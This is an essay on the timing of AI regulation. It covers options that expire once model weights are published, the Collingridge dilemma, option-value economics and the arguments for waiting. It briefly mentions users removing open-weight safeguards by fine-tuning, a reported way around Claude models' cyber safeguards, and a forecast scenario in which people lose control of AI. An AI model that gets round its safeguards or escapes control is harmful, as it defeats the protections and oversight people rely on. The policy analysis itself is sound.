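# AI Choices Where Waiting Forfeits the Option to Act

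## Options that expire and the AI decisions said to have them

A legislature that declines to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) this year can usually pass the same law next year. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems so far, to publish their policies on catastrophic risks, as Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* (2026). A state without such a law has lost some time but can still copy theirs. Publishing a model is harder to undo. On 5 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the numbers that make up its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot can take the file down, but it cannot take back the copies that other people have saved, or repair them if it later finds a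 danger in the model.

Much of the argument about when to regulate AI depends on how many decisions resemble the law and how many resemble the model. The vocabulary comes from economics and finance, where option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. A company that owns land it may build on benefits from being able to wait and see what happens to rents, even if it never builds. Rinehart (2025) applies this idea to regulators in *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, arguing that a regulator can use its authority now or hold it in reserve, and that the flexibility it loses by acting is one of the drawbacks of a new rule.

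The reasoning assumes that the option will still be there later. An expiring option is a course of action that becomes impossible, or much harder, unless someone takes it or keeps it available by a certain time. Its window is the period in which people can still use it. Keeping an option available is often less burdensome than using it. For instance, a register of who owns which AI chips restricts hardly anyone, but without one, a later government that wants to limit the use of those chips may be unable to find them.

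A step is irreversible if it is impossible or very hard to undo, so irreversibility comes in degrees. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These ratings are a researcher's judgements, and some are open to dispute. Policies can also be hard to reverse. An article in Lawfare warns that regulatory mistakes become obstacles that outlast the technologies they targeted. A government may therefore be stuck with a rule it passes too early, but if it waits, it may find that none of the rules it can still choose works any more.

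### Chips, training and published weights

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, thousands of AI chips, which are specialised processors in data centres, run the model over enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

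That gap matters a lot for the timing of rules. To control training, a government has to watch a few very large sites, but to control how people use a dangerous model that already exists, it has to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

Many commercial models never leave their developer's servers. Users query them over the internet, and the developer can refuse requests, keep records, fix faults or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy, alter and run. A hospital or a bank can therefore keep its data on its own machines, and outside researchers can study how the model works inside. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit such models with allowing more open research and testing. They also note that people can modify the models arbitrarily and use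 them without oversight, and that the spread is irreversible. Developers build in safeguards, but users can get round them by fine-tuning, a short course of further training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too large for a single consumer machine, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The size is no great obstacle for a company with a rack of data-centre chips. Moonshot also cut hacking data from the model before releasing the weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A precaution like this reaches every copy if the developer takes it before release. After release, it reaches only the copies whose owners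 choose to replace them, and other people can train the missing skills back in.

### Four ways an option expires

The option to act expires most plainly when copies or devices spread beyond recall. Users have downloaded Chinese open-weight models more than 10 billion times, according to industry ministry figures in People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). One user can download the same file many times, so the number of people who hold a copy must be much smaller, but nobody could collect even a small fraction of those copies. The problem is milder for chips. A rule that every new chip must report its location does not cover chips already sold and in use, but most of the world's AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. Barnett worries about the absolute number of missing chips, which could be enough for one large training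 run even if, say, 95 per cent of the total were accounted for.

An option can also expire when the parties can no longer check compliance. Suppose two rival states agree to delete a dangerous model. Each can destroy its copies, but neither can prove that it has destroyed them all. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A promise not to train the model is easier to check, as long as training needs a site big enough for inspectors to find. That condition is weakening because a given level of ability requires less computing power each year. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a tenfold reduction would take between about seven months and two years. Once training no longer needs such a large site, the states could still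 sign the agreement, but they would have much less reason to trust it.

Agreements can also become harder to reach once the parties learn who gains. While nobody knows which side will lead in a technology, each has some reason to accept limits that bind everyone, since it may end up needing them. Once one side leads, it knows what it would give up by accepting the limits. By this reasoning, the United States and China might accept a cap on military AI systems while the race looks close, but whichever pulls clearly ahead will lose interest.

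The argument is plausible, but it rests on a claim about how states bargain, not on a physical fact about copies or chips. Barnett also sees geopolitical dangers, though for other reasons: AI development could spread to more countries, each of which would have to agree, or the two powers could go to war. Waiting could forfeit the chance of an agreement, but it could also create one as leaders learn more. In Barnett's view, leaders who would refuse intrusive inspections today might accept them if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

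An option expires most slowly when others build on a design until changing it becomes too expensive. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, need shared protocols to exchange messages with tools and with one another. If thousands of companies build products around a protocol that has no reliable check on who is sending a message, adding that check later means changing all those products or breaking some of them. There is also a political obstacle. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group, the industry that grows up around the technology and then takes part in the fight over its regulation. Even so, a society can decide to make the change despite the expense. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to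 reverse, which seems the right order.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that a technology becomes harder to change as people adopt it is much older than the AI debate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at Aston University, gave the standard statement of it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. They seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but control has become slow and expensive by the time those effects are plain. The critic Evgeny Morozov, who chose this dilemma for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quoted a short version of the early problem: "When change is easy, the need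 for it cannot be foreseen".

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air or the problem of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but change is hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes the cause, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People adjust to a technology too, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct control.

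Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, rather than give up on control or rely on better forecasts, and to prefer choices whose errors can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply. In practice, this favours small units over huge ones, short lead times over long ones, and projects with low fixed costs. He regarded this as the same policy as keeping future options open, and called time a "powerful closer of options". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his advice.

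Croy found a weakness in this advice. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. That requires estimating how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could do in the early days. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have budgeted for monitoring it either. Croy also objects to simply keeping as many options open as possible. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so a decision should be judged by whether the useful ones survive.

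Croy's answer to the dilemma is that knowledge accumulates gradually. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 people had decades of experience with cars. This correction seems fair, and it changes the dilemma into a question of whether people will learn enough while they can still act. The answer can differ from one AI decision to the next, since regulators have long experience with product liability, for example, but very little with models that can do research on their own successors.

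The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. The report warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The 1908 example leaves out the lasting effects of acting early and getting it wrong. If regulators had guessed wrong about cars in 1908, the wrong rules might have become entrenched, as cars did.

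People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Rinehart and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) would wait. They argue that existing law can deal with many harms in the meantime and that legislators should learn more before they impose costs they cannot reverse. Barnett would act now by tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and keeping their production limited to a few producers, because he thinks clear evidence may arrive only after the point of no return. Winter and Bullock would keep the option to regulate and decide later. They say governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well.

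## How to value waiting when the chance to act may disappear

The choice between waiting, acting and paying to keep the option depends partly on how likely the danger is, how much a rule costs, and how long the chance to impose it will last. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving land, factories and pollution, and their best-known result favours waiting.

### Why an irreversible step must clear a higher bar

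Suppose a government can preserve a wild valley or flood it for a dam. If it preserves the valley this year, it can still build the dam next year, but it cannot restore a flooded valley. Arrow and Fisher studied this sort of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher reduced the argument to two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). The future benefits are uncertain in the first period, and the decision-maker learns them at the start of the second.

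Suppose the government will learn next year that the dam is worth either 100 more than the valley or 60 less, with equal odds. On average the dam is worth 20 more, so a planner who looks only at averages will build it now. A planner who waits will build in the good case and keep the valley in the bad one, which is worth 50 on average. The difference of 30 is the quasi-option value, the value of the information that the planner can still use because the valley is intact. Building this year makes sense only if the extra year of having the dam is worth more than 30. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk, because choosing after the news is, on average, at least as good as choosing before it.

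Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar conclusion about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their standard example, which Fisher retells, is a factory that costs $1,500 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $150 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $225 or $75 with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now yields an expected profit of $150, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $443 in today's money. A firm that ignored the option to wait would build at any current price above about $136, but taking that option into account raises the threshold to about $234.

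Fisher argued that the two option values are formally the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished quasi-option value, which measures what learning adds if the valley stays wild, from the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the net gain from waiting. In the factory example, the net gain is $293, after subtracting the revenue the firm gives up in the first year.

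On either measure, waiting has value only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. A guide to cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the opportunity to learn as necessary, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Rinehart argues for regulatory patience by applying this reasoning to a new rule instead of the dam.

### When waiting is irreversible too

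If a government makes power stations install scrubbers and then learns that the pollution was harmless, nobody gets the money back. But if it waits, the pollution builds up, and some of the damage may be permanent. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) showed that the unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait, while the permanent damage is a reason to act. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both kinds of irreversibility.

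In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. About 2 per cent of the pollution in the environment disappears each year, and each ton that remains does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal odds. The government does better to wait until then and adopt the policy only if the damage is high, even though the usual calculation puts the benefits of adopting it now at $2.5 billion. Waiting postpones the cost and gives the government an even chance of never paying it, which is worth $1.33 billion. The extra pollution does $1.24 billion of damage, so waiting is worth $87 million more than adopting the policy now.

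That margin is narrow, and small changes reverse it. If only 1 per cent of the pollution disappears each year, the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act now. It should also act now if repealing the policy would recover 90 per cent of its cost. More uncertainty favours waiting. If the later damage will be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, waiting is better by $506 million, because the government would have more reason to regret acting if the damage turned out to be zero.

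Pindyck also built a version in which the government can act at any time and information keeps arriving. Under his main assumptions, acting was right only once the benefits were more than twice the cost, even though the pollution never disappears. So irreversible damage does not automatically justify early action.

In all these examples, the government can still adopt the policy after ten years, although the policy does less good by then. An expiring option may no longer be available at all.

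### A model with a closing window

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A policy costs K and, if a risk is real, averts harm B. The risk is real with probability p, and the government will learn in the next period whether it is. The window for acting stays open until then with probability s. The government can act now and pay K whether or not the risk is real. It can wait, and pay K only if the risk proves real and the window is still open. Or it can pay a smaller amount, c, to guarantee that the window stays open, and then decide.

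With B = 100, K = 20 and c = 3, the choices are worth the following amounts.

| Choice | Value | If p = 0.4 | If p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | pB − K | 20 | −10 |
| Wait | s × p(B − K) | 32s | 8s |
| Pay to hold the window open | p(B − K) − c | 29 | 5 |

If the window were certain to survive (s = 1), waiting would be worth 32 at the higher risk, compared with 20 for acting now. This is the classic result. But the value of waiting falls in proportion to the chance that the window closes, so waiting beats acting only if s is above 20/32, or 0.625. A government that thinks the window has an even chance of surviving should act now if its only choices are to act or wait.

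At the lower risk, acting now is a mistake however quickly the window is closing, because the policy costs 20 and averts only 10 of harm on average. A closing window reduces the value of waiting but doesn't change the policy's cost or benefit. It can still make sense to pay 3 to keep the option, since this is worth a net 5, which is more than waiting for free is worth if s is below 0.625 (the same figure as before, by coincidence).

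Holding the window open is better than acting now if it costs less than the government would expect to waste by acting. Acting now wastes K if the risk turns out not to be real, so the expected waste is (1 − p)K. At the higher risk, that is 12, four times the cost of holding the window open. With these numbers, acting at once is the best choice only when the government is more than 85 per cent sure that the risk is real.

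Venture investor Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, found something similar for companies deciding whether to install AI systems. Tewari compared full deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. The pilot was better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learned to do exceeded the pilot's cost.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The model assumes that the evidence will arrive on time, which favors waiting. Suppose it arrives on time only half the time. Otherwise, a government whose window is still open has to act on what it already knows. At the higher risk, waiting is then worth 26s instead of 32s, and the threshold rises from 0.625 to about 0.77. Holding the window open is still the best choice, but its value falls from 29 to 23. If the chance of timely evidence fell below a quarter, the government would do better to act immediately.

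The possibility of repeal also strengthens the case for acting. If the government can recover half of K when the risk proves unreal, acting now is worth 26 at the higher risk, and waiting is better only if s is above about 0.81. At the lower risk, acting now is still worth −1. The ease of repeal may therefore matter as much as the window, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about how easy repeal would be.

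The model leaves out any harm that occurs during the wait. At the higher risk, if more than 22.5 of the 100 units of harm would occur before the evidence arrived, acting now would be better than waiting, even if the window were certain to stay open. The model also treats the holding measure as certain to work. If it only improves the odds, a measure costing 3 must raise the chance that the window stays open by at least 9 percentage points at the higher risk, or 37.5 points at the lower risk, to be worthwhile.

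Errors about s are probably the most serious problem, since nobody has a good way to measure it. If a government puts s at 0.9 when it is really 0.3, it will wait and get 9.6, when acting would have brought 20. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will act and get 20, when waiting would have brought 28.8. Neither mistake is clearly safer. Paying to hold the window open brings 29 in both cases, so it also protects the government against a bad estimate of s.

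Waiting brings a benefit only if the risk is real, so s should be the chance that the window survives in that case, rather than the average chance. Suppose the window has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the risk is unreal but only a 50 per cent chance if it is real. At the higher risk, waiting is then worth only 16 and the government should act, even though the average chance of survival is 74 per cent, which looks safe enough. The window for acting on AI could plausibly be more likely to close if the risk is real, because models that improve fast enough to be dangerous may also spread quickly or become cheap to train.

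### Whether evidence comes with time or with use

In the model, evidence arrives automatically in the next period. Economists who study AI disagree about where that evidence would come from, so their advice on timing differs. They also use "waiting" to mean either delaying regulation, which lets the technology spread in the meantime, or delaying adoption, which holds it back. The classic result can support either kind of waiting, depending on whether people consider the rule or the technology irreversible.

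*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) treats adoption as the step that may be irreversible. In its model, a new technology makes every sector grow faster, but it may bring a disaster at an unknown date, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology. A sector should adopt it once the extra output outweighs the expected loss, which depends on the chance of disaster, the chance of being stuck and the size of the damage. The best path starts with the least dangerous sectors, moves slowly at first, and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

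Acemoglu and Lensman also found that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology grows faster. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a disaster would be worse if growth were faster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay gives up relatively little. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

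Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed one assumption and got nearly the opposite advice. In his model people discover harms only by using AI, and the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. If society can reverse the adoption, it should adopt fully or not at all, and it may be right to adopt even when it expects to lose at first. For example, suppose the damage would be twice the benefit and society values next period at 90 per cent of this one. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of damage is below 50 per cent. With learning, it should adopt up to about 66 per cent, because it can stop after one bad period or carry on safely if nothing goes wrong. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the formula for this threshold where the payoffs imply a plus.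 The 66 per cent follows from the payoffs.)

Gans also finds a reason for caution if adoption is irreversible, and the best choice is often partial adoption. Even a somewhat pessimistic society may want to adopt a little AI to learn about its effects. Testing could make it possible to learn without real adoption, which is how Gans interprets the beta tests in a 2023 paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* compares what a developer gains from such testing with what society gains.

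Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Laboratory tests can show that a model can help with a cyberattack before anyone uses it for one, but they are much less likely to show how a decade of using chatbots affects schoolchildren. So the right pace may differ between harms from the same model.

### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and as time passes. Some effects appear only when enough people have used the technology for long enough. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

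The regulator could respond with taxes, a permanent cap or some more elaborate scheme. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in this period if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator resets the cap as it learns more.

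Their first theorem is that this policy gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, however the company learns and however much it likes risk. The proof has two parts. If the company knows nothing that the regulator does not, no policy can do better than the regulator's own preferred path. If the company does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. A company that likes risk will hold back only if it has learned something worrying or expects that it might, and society then benefits from the restraint too. Taxes on going too slowly or too fast could distort this useful signal. The pair had made a similar argument for hard limits in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), where the company learned only by scaling up. They compared those limits to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products on a small scale.

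The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another policy would be better. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee. Time consistency is attractive for AI because few people would trust a government to follow a ten-year plan.

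The theorems do not determine where the cap should be. The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, so a badly informed regulator will set a bad cap and follow it consistently. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models was premature, because people have since learned a lot from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant harm.

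More importantly for expiring options, the regulator in their model can always impose next period's cap, even though it can't reverse the company's past expansion. In the simple model above, this means s is always 1. If the regulator could lose the power to impose caps, for instance because the company had published its model's weights, it would have a reason to set the early caps lower than the theorem implies.

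### When to learn first

A pause in development is useful only if people learn something during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a pause should come if its purpose is safety research. Gan considers a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The group judges that development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI, while surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 per cent for such an outcome.

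In Gan's model, the value of pausing for another month is the protection it adds against future danger, minus the danger of running the current AI model for that month. Early on, the current AI model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a pause is worth a lot. Towards the end, the current AI model is dangerous and there is less to protect against. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause starts to do more harm than good at about month 16.

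Under the basic assumptions, it is best to pause at the very start. A 12-month pause then, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If safety research becomes three times as productive on the later models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is a little after month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk to 27 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

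Gan then adds two limits that a regulator might promise to enforce. The risk in any one month must stay within a ceiling, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival does not catch up. With the more productive later research and a ceiling of roughly 14 per cent a month, a pause meets both limits only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, the laboratory does not learn enough to protect the final models. If it begins later, the risk has already exceeded the ceiling. Simple calls to act early or to wait do not account for both ends of this range. With the scenario's own ceiling of about 5 per cent a month, no pause of this type works, because the laboratory would need 35.5 months of learning and the deadline allows 12.

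A stricter policy can meet the 5 per cent ceiling. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Below 57 per cent, no policy can meet both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the regulator would be making a promise without knowing whether it was possible to keep.

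Gan also calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, a rule limiting the share of computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer and learn nothing. Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline. In models of races between states, each side reacts to the other.

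## The case for waiting: early rules are hard to undo

People who want governments to wait argue mainly that existing law already covers much of the harm AI does, and that a bad new rule is very hard to remove. Few of them use formal models.

### The law that already exists

AI companies move faster than governments, which policy writers call the pacing problem. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, concludes that a widening gap is often a reason for governments to hold back, though the usual conclusion is that they should hurry. Rinehart reasons that problems appear only as a market develops, so a legislature that rushes to close the gap may get the rules wrong. American states were rushing. Rinehart cites a count of 636 state AI bills in 2024, and another 444 were pending before the end of January 2025.

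In his account waiting costs little, because it doesn't leave a legal vacuum. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection law, powers to recall products and a long list of court cases. The Justice Department had taken on Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission had reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms. The attorney general of Massachusetts simply announced that the state's existing law applied to AI. Rinehart wants other states to do likewise, fill any gaps they find and concentrate on harms that have actually happened. (The figure of 500 mixes binding rules with advisory notices, so it says little about how much of this law anyone can enforce.)

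Rinehart's main example of a premature rule was a Texas bill. It would have made companies write risk reports and impact assessments and revise them whenever a model changed substantially. The policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out that this happens almost monthly with a frontier language model. The bill would also have created a council with power to issue binding rules on "ethical" AI. But the legislative process can evidently stop some of the worst ideas before they become law. Texas passed a much narrower law later that year, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill that Rinehart had criticised.

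Rinehart treats speculative dangers separately. He thinks the federal government should handle them, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". He doesn't develop the point, but a sensible reason for it is that nobody knows which danger is real, and a government can watch for many of them for less than it would cost to prevent each one. However, detection helps only if someone can still act on the result, and they rarely can once a model's weights are public. It also requires expert testers with access to the models, and consumer protection law doesn't provide them.

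### Permissionless innovation and normal technology

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, makes a more general case for restraint. He defends permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be able to develop and use new technologies without first asking for approval. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, permissionless innovation means that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

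This puts the burden of proof on the regulator. For most products that seems reasonable, since a regulator who waits for proof can still act on it. With an expiring option, the threat may become concrete only after the option has expired, so Thierer's exception would apply too late to be useful.

Thierer has not softened his view as AI has advanced. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the plan as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. A new department is a good example of a step that is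 hard to reverse, because its staff would have little reason to report that the country no longer needed them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar advice from a different starting point. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but did so slowly. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and gives policymakers two instructions: "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that updates its software promptly and keeps good backups is harder to hurt, whichever model an attacker uses.

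According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal. This critic thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology.

The two arguments for waiting treat expiring options differently. Rinehart assumes that governments will still be able to regulate later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and limiting their spread. If they are right, a government that loses the chance to contain dangerous models loses little, because containment would have failed anyway. This argument is stronger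 than Rinehart's on this point because it holds even if governments lose the option to act later.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, states openly that the framework applies "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues are testing how close that is. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents had written, and the team will repeat the tests as models improve. They also call resilience the most neglected defence today and say it "must become central". That means spending money and reforming institutions now, so their advice to wait applies only to restricting the technology.

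### How a premature rule survives

Once a rule exists, some people benefit from keeping it. Companies hire compliance staff and consultants, who would lose work if the rule were repealed. Large firms can spread the fixed cost of complying over more sales than small ones can. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this point about the privacy laws of more than 20 American states. An established company may therefore prefer to keep a costly rule that is worse for its smaller rivals. Rinehart adds that companies also want clear rules because uncertainty and lawsuits are expensive. A firm that has already paid to comply has little to gain from revisiting the rule.

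A legislature must also find time to repeal a law. In the United States, a repeal must pass both chambers and avoid or survive a veto, just as the original law did. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto will make heavy AI regulation hard to pass. The veto would also make such a law hard to repeal once it was in force.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is one example. By the late 1980s, digital tape recorders let ordinary people make nearly perfect copies of music, and the music industry considered them a threat to its existence, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *I'm in Love with My Car* recounts. Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a system that stopped people from making copies of copies. But consumers showed little interest in the machines, the royalties were disappointing,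 and people copied music with personal computers instead.

In 1998 the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, a pocket player for MP3 files. According to Harvard's *Recording Industry Ass'n of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*, it argued that the player broke the law because it lacked the required copy controls. O'Scannlain's (1999) appeals court opinion in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* rejected that claim. It found that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device under the Act, because the player took its files from a computer's hard drive and the Act's definitions left computers out. The Act was out of date within seven years, yet it stayed in force. In 2014 a group representing musicians and record companies used it to sue carmakers over dashboard systems that copied CDs, and also lost.

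The Act supports the claims that early rules miss their target and that they linger. It is weaker evidence that they do lasting damage, since the Rio stayed on sale and the iPod followed in 2001. The Act's narrow definition limited the harm. If Congress had covered every machine that could copy music, personal computers might have needed copy controls too. Waiting would not have helped the record companies either. They had been selling unprotected CDs since the early 1980s, and by 1992 they could no longer change the discs in people's homes.

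Nuclear power is the usual example of regulation that does serious damage, and its rules have persisted in the way Rinehart fears. American safety rules developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and companies with other designs had to seek exemptions from requirements that did not suit them. Congress did not order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write a framework for other designs until 2019, and it set a deadline of 2027.

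The most notorious waste of money in the industry has a different lesson, because the expensive rule came late, after most of the money had been spent. A utility began building the Shoreham plant on Long Island in the early 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission required emergency plans for the area around every plant. The county and state refused to take part in one because they thought nobody could evacuate Long Island in time. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, which had cost roughly $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

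Other rules disappear quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models under export control, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, falls in between. An article listed under Reason's *Adam Thierer* calls it a rushed attempt that left lawmakers "scrambling to fix their own mistakes", but they postponed it before it took effect. The argument that early rules persist is therefore much stronger against statutes and new agencies than against executive orders, and weaker still against a law with an expiry date.

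### What a short-lived mistake costs

A government can face the consequences of an order even after withdrawing it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

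Some people who take AI risk seriously thought the order set their cause back. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the order slowed the most safety-focused laboratory and made AI policy more partisan. On this view, political support is limited, and a government that uses it on a poorly explained emergency will have less when a worse one comes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add that users around the world lost trust in American AI, and that reversing the order will not easily restore that trust.

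The argument is plausible, but American politics in the following months did not support it. By November Londono, who favours light rules, was describing a new Congress that wanted heavy ones. But one order that lasted 18 days is a weak test. A major law that failed publicly for years could do much more to discredit the next one.

### Whether the option survives the wait

The option to regulate later has value only if the regulator can still use it. Rinehart assumes that regulators will still be able to act later but does not estimate how likely that is, even though this likelihood can determine whether waiting or acting is better, as in the illustrative model above. Winter and Bullock add that governments need a long time to build institutions that regulate well, so a government may run out of time even while a rule is still technically possible.

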